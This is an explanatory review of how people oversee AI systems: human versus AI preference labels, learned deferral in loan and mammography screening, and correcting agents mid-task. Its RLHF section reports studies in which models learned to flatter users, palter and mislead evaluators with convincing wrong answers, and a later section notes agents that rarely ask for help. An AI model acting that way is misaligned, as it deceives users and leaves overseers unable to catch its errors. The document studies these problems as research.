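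Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but was no better without that instruction. It also did not improve significantly on tests of bias.

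The preference results call for some caution because the contractors who supplied the training data also did most of the judging. A separate group of labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so it is unlikely that the model had just learned one team's habits. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of human judgments, because the baseline model was trained on neither those judgments nor the human-written answers.

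### Replacing the labeller with an AI

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the training process but has a language model choose between the outputs. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained models both ways and asked people to judge the results. They started with a model that had been trained on example responses but not yet with reinforcement learning.

| What human evaluators judged | Starting model | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
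|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often they preferred the trained model to the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies: the same measure | – | 64% | 63% |
| Share of replies they rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on summaries and helpful replies were not statistically significant. Evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Combining AI and human labels was no better than using human labels alone, although the researchers think other ways of combining them might be. They estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

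For these tasks, human labels had no advantage even when people judged the results. But human judgment still shaped the AI's labels. Lee and colleagues chose the labelling prompts that best reproduced human preferences, and they needed some human labels to measure how well each prompt worked. They also found that the AI's choice could depend on which output came first, so they asked for each judgment twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the answers.

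More recent work is less favourable to AI labellers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared human and AI judgments of long answers with references and found substantially different patterns. On some data, the AI judges responded to superficial features such as the length of an answer or the year of a cited work. They also differed from people in how they penalised inconsistent citations.

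A different problem is that AI judges can favour models trained on data from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found this bias when the judge was the same model as the one that generated the data, was descended from it, or belonged to the same family. A developer who uses one family of models both to write training examples and to label outputs could mistake this bias for a sign of quality.

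AI and human judges can also appear to disagree more than they do. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority verdict of four AI judges favoured a newly trained model over its predecessor in 63.3% of comparisons, while the human majority favoured it in 50.7%. But the human judges declared far more ties, and when ties are excluded, the new model won about 83% of the AI verdicts and 85% of the human ones. The human judges were non-experts and the test was small, so the result shows only that both groups agreed on which model was better.

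The gap between training on human labels and training on AI labels can be larger for tasks with more objective answers. *Taurus* (2026) trained models to outline structures in CT scans, using either human labels or labels from an AI system. The models trained on AI labels did much worse. In one dataset, 13 of the 78 AI-made training labels had the wrong orientation. The test scored models against human labels from the same datasets, which favours models that learned those labellers' conventions. The researchers also had more accurate versions of their labelling system but did not use those versions' labels for training.

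Developers can sometimes do without human or AI labellers if they can check an output automatically. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trained a reward model for images and text on labels from simple automatic checks. The model improved results by 5.1 points on a measure of how often captions mention things that are not in the picture, but it predicted preferences on a standard benchmark less accurately than the reward model it replaced. The automatic checks did not capture everything people look for in an answer.

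### Using a few human labels well

AI labels are cheap, but collecting more of them doesn't remove their bias. Suppose people prefer the longer of two letters 55% of the time and an AI judge prefers it 70% of the time. With 100,000 AI labels, a developer would know the AI's rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but that rate would still be 15 points higher than the human rate. A random sample of 400 human labels would give the human rate to within about five points, which is enough to reveal the bias.

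*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies cases where a developer has many AI labels and fewer human ones. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reports proofs that combining the two can recover human preferences under certain conditions. The human labels must cover the kinds of request on which the AI is biased. For example, human labels on loan letters would reveal little about the AI's bias in medical advice.

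Another approach is to send people the comparisons that the AI is most likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) has a language model label everything first and trains a reward model on those labels. The spread of rewards then helps identify groups of labels that are probably right or probably wrong. People correct the doubtful ones, and the process repeats. The paper reports labels as good as those from full human annotation, with most of the human work avoided. This depends on the AI's mistakes standing out in the rewards. If the AI consistently prefers long letters, the reward model can learn that preference too, and the rewards would not show that those labels are doubtful.

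Developers can also use a machine to extend a small set of human labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to label further comparisons. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained on 50,000 original labels, 100 times as many as their method needed. In a small evaluation, people preferred the model trained with the probe's labels in 76.2% of comparisons under one training method. It did worse than the model trained on all the original labels under a second method, which was more sensitive to labelling errors. The number of human labels a developer needs therefore depends partly on the training method.

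### Disagreement and whose preferences count

The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, but they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training group with 72% accuracy and those of other labellers with 70%. They therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

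*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes from disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experience. Clearer instructions or a second opinion can help when a labeller misreads a letter. But if one labeller values brevity and another wants a full explanation, neither has made a mistake, and a developer who takes the majority view is choosing one preference over the other.

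Training can greatly amplify that choice. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer a full letter and 27% a brief one, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. Suppose also that the language model was equally likely to write either before training. Under the formula with the drift penalty, the best strategy is to write full letters e<sup>1/*β*</sup> times as often as brief ones. With *β* = 1, the model would write full letters 73% of the time, matching the labellers. With *β* = 0.1, it would write about 22,000 full letters for every brief one.

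One response to disagreement between labellers is to discard the contested cases. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had a small group of PhD students label its data and removed the 15% of samples on which they could not agree. This produces cleaner data but removes the cases that would show where people differ. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead has the reward model predict a spread of scores as well as an average, which distinguishes an answer people disagree about from one that everyone finds mediocre. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to preserve diversity lose it if they finish by selecting a single answer as the target.

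Some labels may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that RLHF assumes people already have a preference about an output and that the labelling task captures it. A labeller with no view on two nearly identical letters still has to choose, and the screen layout might influence her choice. Averaging more labels would then measure the layout's effect more precisely. The paper accepts that many labels carry information, and recommends finding out how much before deciding how to combine them.

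The choice of labellers also affects the result. Ouyang and colleagues say that their labellers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that usually only one person labelled each comparison. The researchers wrote the instructions and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, so the model also reflected the priorities of both groups. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. *Hidden Consensus* cites a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI vary with the person and the context. It also cites a study which found that changing the demographic mix of labellers can change how the trained model behaves.

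AI labellers are not neutral either. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' content moderation judgments with those of human labellers from different groups. In one set of tests, the models and the people judged different datasets, and the models' judgments were consistently closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa. When the models and people judged the same dataset, the closest group varied by model. A company that replaces its human labellers with an AI therefore still favours some people's views, and may find it harder to tell which people those are.

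### Rewarding answers that persuade

Labellers can reward only the qualities they notice. If a false answer looks right, a labeller may prefer it to a true one, and the reward model will learn to score such answers highly. A mistake in the training labels can therefore make the model produce more false answers, whereas a reviewer who accepts a false answer because of automation bias makes a single error.

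People's preference for agreement is one source of such mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found in preference data from the AI company Anthropic that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy those preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

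*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF in a simulated marketplace. The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. The model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements). Satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to honesty. The experiment didn't test AI labels, so it doesn't show whether they would have avoided the problem.

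*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem, which measured whether people could still recognise models' wrong answers after the models were trained with RLHF. The models answered questions about long passages and solved programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

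| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, even though people approved of their outputs more often. When answering questions, they learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their incorrect programs became harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong.

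Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They did not rerun the other experiments, so those results are in doubt but not refuted.

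The figures from Wen and colleagues are thus weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The research on flattery and the GPT-4o update point to the same mechanism, however, so the evidence for a general risk doesn't depend on those figures. The risk is greatest where labellers can't check what they are approving. Without the applicant's file, a labeller can tell whether a loan refusal letter is clear and polite, but not whether it gives the true reason for the refusal. The bank could check the stated reason against its records and use human labels for the tone.

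## Sending only the uncertain cases to a person

A person who checks every output of an accurate AI sees many more correct answers than errors, so she has many more chances to introduce a mistake than to fix one. Deferral reduces this risk by sending her only some cases, usually those where the AI's confidence is lowest. The AI decides the rest fully autonomously, so no one changes its correct answers or its errors.

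### How the rule works

Suppose a bank's model predicts whether loan applicants will repay or default. If it estimates that an applicant has a 3% risk of default, it is 97% confident that she will repay. At a 97% risk, it would be equally confident that she will default, and at a 50% risk, the two outcomes would be equally likely. The bank chooses a confidence threshold, such as 90%. The model decides every application for which its confidence is at least that high, and a loan officer decides the rest. The officer can decide without seeing the model's answer, which avoids automation bias.

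A threshold of 90% is arbitrary unless the bank knows how well its officers would do on the same applications. A better rule compares expected losses, which are the harm of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability. For a case *x*, the AI should defer when

*L*<sub>AI</sub>(*x*) > *L*<sub>person</sub>(*x*) + *c*

where *c* is the cost of review. If every error costs the same amount, *E*, and the AI is right with probability *p* and the person with probability *h*, the condition becomes *h* − *p* > *c*/*E*. If a review costs €20 and an error costs €1,000, the person has to be more than two percentage points likelier than the AI to be right.

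Some errors are often more harmful than others. Suppose an AI clears a mammogram (a breast X-ray) but puts the risk of cancer at 3%, and that a missed cancer counts as a loss of 100, an unnecessary recall for further tests as 1, and a radiologist's time as 0.5. Accepting the AI's answer has an expected loss of 3. Sending the case to a radiologist who would catch 80% of such cancers and recall 10% of the healthy women has an expected loss of about 0.7, or 1.2 including her time. The AI should therefore send her the case, even though it is 97% likely to be right and she would be right only about 90% of the time.

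### An example with 10,000 cases

Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on 10,000 cases but only 80% accurate on the 2,000 where it is least confident, and that people are 90% accurate on those 2,000.

| Cases | Accuracy of the AI | Errors by the AI alone | Errors with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 most confident | 98.75% | 100 | 100 |
| 2,000 least confident | 80% | 400 | 200 |
| All 10,000 | 95% | 500 | 300 |

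Deferral raises accuracy to 97%, even though people are less accurate on the deferred cases than the AI is overall. People only need to be more accurate than the AI on the deferred cases, where the AI is right 80% of the time. The 2,000 reviews prevent 200 errors, so at €20 a review, the bank pays €200 for each error it prevents.

Sending more cases to people could undo some of the gain. If the AI is 96% accurate on the next 1,000 cases and people are 93% accurate, sending those cases to people as well would add 30 errors.

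Deferral can also make a reviewer useful who would otherwise lower accuracy. The reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers makes a 95% accurate AI less accurate if she reviews every case. If she reviewed only the 2,000 cases where the AI is least confident, she would raise overall accuracy to 96.2%, because the AI is 80% accurate on those cases and her review helps whenever its accuracy is below about 91%.

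### Calibrated confidence

The expected-loss rule works only if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, in 95% of those where it reports 95%, and so on. Developers can check this by grouping past cases by confidence and counting the correct answers in each group.

Suppose a model reports 97% confidence on a group of loan applications but gets only 85% of them right. Officers who are 90% accurate would do better, but the rule leaves these applications with the model because its reported confidence is higher than the officers' accuracy. Overconfidence matters less if the bank sends officers the fifth of cases where the model is least confident, since the model then only has to rank its answers correctly by how likely they are to be right.

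Deferral also needs confidence that varies with the chance of error, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that reports 95% confidence on every case and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the bank can't use that confidence to find the model's errors.

### Learning where people are stronger

A fixed threshold reflects how confident the AI is but not whether a person would do better. Suppose a model is 80% accurate, and equally unsure, on 1,000 applications from shops and 1,000 from software start-ups. Officers are 95% accurate on the shops but only 70% accurate on the start-ups. A fixed threshold would send all 2,000 applications to the officers, who would make 350 errors. Learned deferral uses past decisions to estimate where people do better than the AI. It would send the officers only the shops' applications and leave the start-ups' to the model, reducing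 the total to 250 errors.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better than the AI at diagnosing cirrhosis but worse at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. A system that divided the cases between them reduced the number needing a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) tested learned deferral on images from 100 classes. The AI alone was 79.3% accurate. The researchers simulated experts who were 94% accurate on some classes and guessed on the rest. When the experts knew between 30 and 90 of the classes, learned deferral was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a method based on confidence scores. For other experts, the two methods were about equally accurate. The gain is modest, and real experts' strengths are rarely as clear-cut as in this simulation.

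*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to choose between several experts and decide what information the chosen expert should receive. It adds the expert's fee and the cost of the information to the expected loss.

### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, applied learned deferral to medical imaging. Their system, CoDoC, is an add-on for an existing diagnostic AI. It learns from each past patient's AI score (from 0 for no disease to 1 for disease), the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It doesn't need the images.

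CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinician does better at each score the AI gives. Deferral changes the result only where the two would disagree. At a score where the AI would clear patients, CoDoC defers to the clinician if the benefit of catching disease the AI would miss outweighs the harm of wrongly flagging healthy patients. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) gives an example in which the AI decides alone at very low and very high scores, and the clinician decides in between. CoDoC can't distinguish between two patients with the same score, even if the clinician would be much better at diagnosing one of them.

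Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reading flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

| Who decided | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
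| The first radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with the same radiologists, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with the same radiologists, set to reduce false positives | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When set to reduce false positives, CoDoC found about as many cancers as the radiologists and cut their readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The researchers report 25% fewer false positives, although their specificity figures imply a reduction of about 20%. When set to find more cancers, CoDoC produced about a quarter more false positives than the radiologists. The researchers still classed its specificity as no worse because they allowed a margin of five percentage points, which is generous given that the radiologists wrongly flagged only 3.9% of women without cancer.

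CoDoC therefore achieved synergy, doing better than both the AI alone and the radiologists alone, but only in a simulation. In the simulation, it left about two-thirds of cases wholly to the AI, although radiologists had actually read every image. Dvijotham and Cemgil confirm that the research used only historical data and did not take place in working clinics.

The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems, while requiring one human reading for every three or four patients. It did not improve on the two most accurate systems. They then fitted a more flexible rule directly to the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage, and still found almost no room for improvement. Deferral based on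 confidence can't help if there is no range of scores where the clinician does better than the AI.

### Trials in breast screening

Screening programmes have tested partial forms of deferral on patients. In Sweden, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used an AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women who were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI.

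The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. A radiologist read every examination, and a second radiologist also read those that scored 10. The score ranked examinations by risk, with about a tenth at each level, so a 10 did not mean a particular probability of cancer. The radiologists could see the score, and after reading the images themselves they could display the AI's marks around suspicious areas.

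In one trial, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and false positives did not rise significantly. The trial combined triage with marks on the images, so how much each contributed to these results is unknown.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's latest results. It compares rates of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with the usual reading. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports this as a 12% reduction. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18%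 increase, so the result shows only that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue), so harmless cancers are less likely to explain most of the rise.

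*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5% and displayed an alert if a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious. Two radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged normal. In the comparison group, neither radiologist used the AI-supported software.

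The radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. Some used it for examinations tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, which gave the AI group easier cases. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but MASAI provides stronger evidence because it was randomised.

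Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared every examination it tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, with 15% fewer recalls. The programme would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among 154,891 of these examinations, or about one in 7,700. The AI's alerts led to the discovery of 204 cancers.

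Both studies compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so they provide evidence of augmentation but can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI alone. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, which used an AI as an independent reader, comes closer to showing this (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that the AI alone and the AI with one radiologist each performed as well as two radiologists. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and led to 4% fewer recalls.

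### Where deferral breaks down

Deferral gives people no chance to correct errors the AI makes with high confidence. In the 10,000-case example, these are 100 of the 300 remaining errors, and better reviewers would not reduce that number. The 20 cancers in PRAIM are real examples, and there may have been more. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI rated normal, almost twice the rate in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists less careful. They typically spent 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag. But the numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, so the difference could have other causes.

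An organisation can look for errors the AI made with confidence by having people check a random sample of the cases it handles alone. A sample of 400 from the 8,000 confident cases in the example would contain about five errors. That is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but enough to show that it is below 10%.

A threshold can also stop working when the population changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect patients' care. The researchers had to recalibrate the threshold because the data differed from those in the earlier retrospective study. Kalyan Sivasailam, head of an Indian radiology AI company, told an Indian news agency that MASAI's results would be hard to reproduce in India, where equipment and image quality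 vary far more than in Sweden.

Updating the AI can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of a mammography AI gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. A hospital that kept its threshold after the update would send different cases for extra review.

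Retraining the deferral rule can help when an AI is less accurate at a new site. Dvijotham and colleagues applied an AI trained on British and American data to women at another American screening centre, and its accuracy fell. Retraining their deferral rule, CoDoC, on local cases made the combination of AI and radiologists more accurate than either alone, and as few as 40 cases were enough for some improvement. However, retraining requires the true diagnosis for each case, and missed cancers can take years to appear.

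People may also do worse when they see only hard cases. If the bank measured its officers' 90% accuracy on ordinary applications, they might be only 78% accurate on the difficult ones. They would then make 440 errors on the 2,000 deferred cases, more than the AI's 400, and overall accuracy would fall to 94.6%.

The mix of cases might also affect how people judge them. If the AI in PRAIM had cleared the examinations it tagged as normal, 15.7 per 1,000 of the remaining examinations in the AI group would have had a detected cancer, instead of 6.4. Radiologists who see cancer more than twice as often might change how readily they recall women. Neither CoDoC's simulation nor the PRAIM calculation tests this, because both used readings by radiologists who saw the full range of cases.

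An AI may also defer too rarely. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* reports that an AI trained with an earlier method learned never to defer. The AI's errors on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring offered no benefit during training, even though the AI still made errors on new images. An AI agent may decide for itself when to ask for help, instead of following a threshold that its operator controls. If it rarely asks, the operator has little more control than if the agent were fully autonomous.

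## Correcting AI agents while they work

AI agents work through a job in many steps, using software tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Deferral assigns each case to a person or the AI at the start, but an agent can begin a job well and go wrong halfway through. A person who notices the mistake in time can correct it before the agent builds on it.

### How errors compound

If a bank's AI agent opens the wrong person's tax return while assembling a loan application, it will calculate the wrong income, and every figure based on that income will also be wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the other steps went, and nothing repairs a mistake, the agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right completes a 50-step task only about 36% of the time.

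Now suppose a person checks every step, corrects a share *a* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. The chance of completing the task becomes

[*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]<sup>*n*</sup>

If a person corrects half of the agent's wrong steps and spoils none of the right ones, the agent completes the task about 60% of the time. If the person also spoils 1% of the right steps, the rate drops back to 37%. If they spoil 2%, it drops to 22%, well below the agent's rate alone.

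Early checks also save work. Suppose the checks catch every error, and the agent then repeats all the steps since the last check it passed. It takes 137 steps on average to complete the 50-step task with a single check at the end, but 61 with a check after every ten steps.

Real agents follow the formula only loosely. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested them on 436 tasks in professional software. The best agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 45.9% of single operations, such as adjusting an image's brightness, and 24.4% of whole tasks within one program, such as drawing a badminton court. Human experts took an average of 5.1 steps for the single operations and 20.4 for the whole tasks. If errors had compounded as in the formula, the agent would have completed about 4% of the whole tasks. Either it repaired some of its mistakes or its errors were concentrated in certain tasks. It completed none of the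 ten workflows that involved several programs, which took experts 87 steps.

### Ways to step in

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system that gives people several ways to correct an agent. With plan approval, the agent lists the steps it plans to take, and the user can edit the list, ask for a new one or accept it. A loan officer could catch the mistaken request for the carpenter's payslips at this stage, before the carpenter hears from the bank. If the agent later needs a new plan, it must get the user's approval again.

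The user and the agent share a browser, so the user can pause the agent, do part of the job herself and hand control back. She can only do this in time if she is watching when the agent goes wrong.

The system also asks for permission before some actions. Developers label each type of action by whether the user could undo it. The agent can always scroll without asking, but it needs approval to upload a file. Clicking a button might be harmless or might buy something, so a language model judges whether to ask the user. If that model wrongly treats a purchase as harmless, the user doesn't get a chance to stop it.

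Finally, the agent can request help, for example with solving a CAPTCHA. It is instructed to do its best to complete the task alone before asking the user. This reduces interruptions, but the agent can keep working on a problem that the user could have solved in seconds.

Adding these controls doesn't seem to have made the agent itself less capable. When the developers ran Magentic-UI without a user and approved every action automatically, it did about as well on two standard tests as their earlier, fully autonomous system.

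*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies found Magentic-UI and two similar systems, CowPilot and Cocoa, performed better with human involvement than without it. It cites the same result for Collaborative Gym, a benchmark on which agents work with real or simulated users. However, communication errors occurred in 65% of cases with real users, and communication problems with simulated users made tasks take more steps.

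### How much of the work the person does

ProSoftArena compared agents working alone with agents that received one of two forms of human help. In one, an expert watched the agent and took over when it made a serious mistake. In the other, the agent could request help with a command, and the expert did only what it asked. These tests used two AI models and Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. The times in the table are averages per task and cover only the seconds the expert spent operating the computer.

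| Model and type of task | Success alone | Success with takeover | Takeovers and expert's time | Success with help requests | Requests and expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single operations | 55.6% | 100% | 1.0 (16.0 s) | 55.6% | None |
| GPT-5, whole tasks | 26.7% | 73.3% | 2.9 (47.5 s) | 33.3% | 0.3 (2.7 s) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, single operations | 38.9% | 100% | 1.4 (20.8 s) | 38.9% | None |
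| Qwen2.5-VL, whole tasks | 6.7% | 66.7% | 3.9 (62.4 s) | 13.3% | 0.2 (2.6 s) |

Takeover raised Qwen2.5-VL's success rate on whole tasks from 6.7% to 66.7% and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. Takeover clearly helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the percentages match one and ten successes in only 15 tasks.

Much of that gain may have come from the expert doing the task. On whole tasks, experts working alone took an average of 83.1 seconds, while those who took over from Qwen2.5-VL spent 62.4 seconds operating the computer. On single operations, the experts who took over spent 20.8 seconds, longer than the 14.8 seconds that experts averaged alone. The comparison is rough because the averages for experts alone cover all 13 programs in the benchmark. But each takeover lasted about 16 seconds, roughly the time an expert needs for a single operation, which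 suggests that the experts often carried out an operation for the agent instead of just redirecting it. So some of the fall in the number of steps may be work that moved from the agent to the person.

Experts also had to watch the agent between takeovers, so they may have spent more time than they would have spent doing the task alone. An expert had completed each task when the researchers checked the benchmark, but experts working with the agent failed at about 30% of the whole tasks. Takeover improved on the agent alone, but probably not on the expert alone. A better test of the agent's contribution would give experts the same amount of time without the agent and count how many tasks they finished.

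The agents gained little from being able to ask for help because they seldom asked. Neither model asked for help with individual operations, although GPT-5 failed at 44% of them and Qwen2.5-VL at 61%. When given whole tasks, the models asked only once every three to five tasks, and each completed about one more in 15.

However, those requests took less than three seconds of an expert's time per task. For each second of operating time, they added about 2.5 percentage points to the success rate on whole tasks, compared with about one point for takeover. Each model gained only one extra success, so this difference could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that the help was useful when the agents asked for it, but that they were poor at recognising when they needed it. An agent that asked at the right moments would save the expert from watching.

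### Reading the record of an agent's actions

A person who doesn't watch an agent can check its work afterwards. Magentic-UI keeps a record of the agent's steps, explanations and screenshots. In three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people find mistakes using such records.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could change the plan or take over the browser. They and the agent got one of nine completed attempts wrong when adding a pizza to an online shopping cart, five of ten when listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and ten of 12 when calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

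In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. Approving a plan to look up ticket prices would not have revealed either assumption, because the agent made both while carrying out the plan.

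The researchers then tried shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took longer with the checklist, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the flowchart, including time spent thinking aloud. The comparison is tentative because the tasks also differed between the summaries. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

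In the final study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this display with the standard one. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| | Standard display | Display with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

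These counts follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The checklist helped participants identify wrong answers faster, but they missed just as many. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting correct answers that participants would otherwise have rejected. Participants also became more confident in their mistakes, perhaps because the checklist showed a green tick wherever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

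Reviewing an answer took almost four minutes with either display. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. Checking an agent this way can take as much human work as the agent was supposed to save. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

### Feedback between attempts

People can also comment on an agent's finished work and let it try again. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that can compare agents with and without this feedback. It consists of 322 paid jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. Experienced freelancers divide each job into 5 to 20 criteria, then pass or fail the agent's work on each one and explain why.

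An agent that revises its work using these comments learns about the criteria used to grade it, which is more guidance than most clients would give. The researchers also chose simple, fixed-price jobs with clear requirements, so success on them is weak evidence about longer projects. The researchers all work for Upwork, which has a commercial interest in showing that agents do better with freelancers' help.

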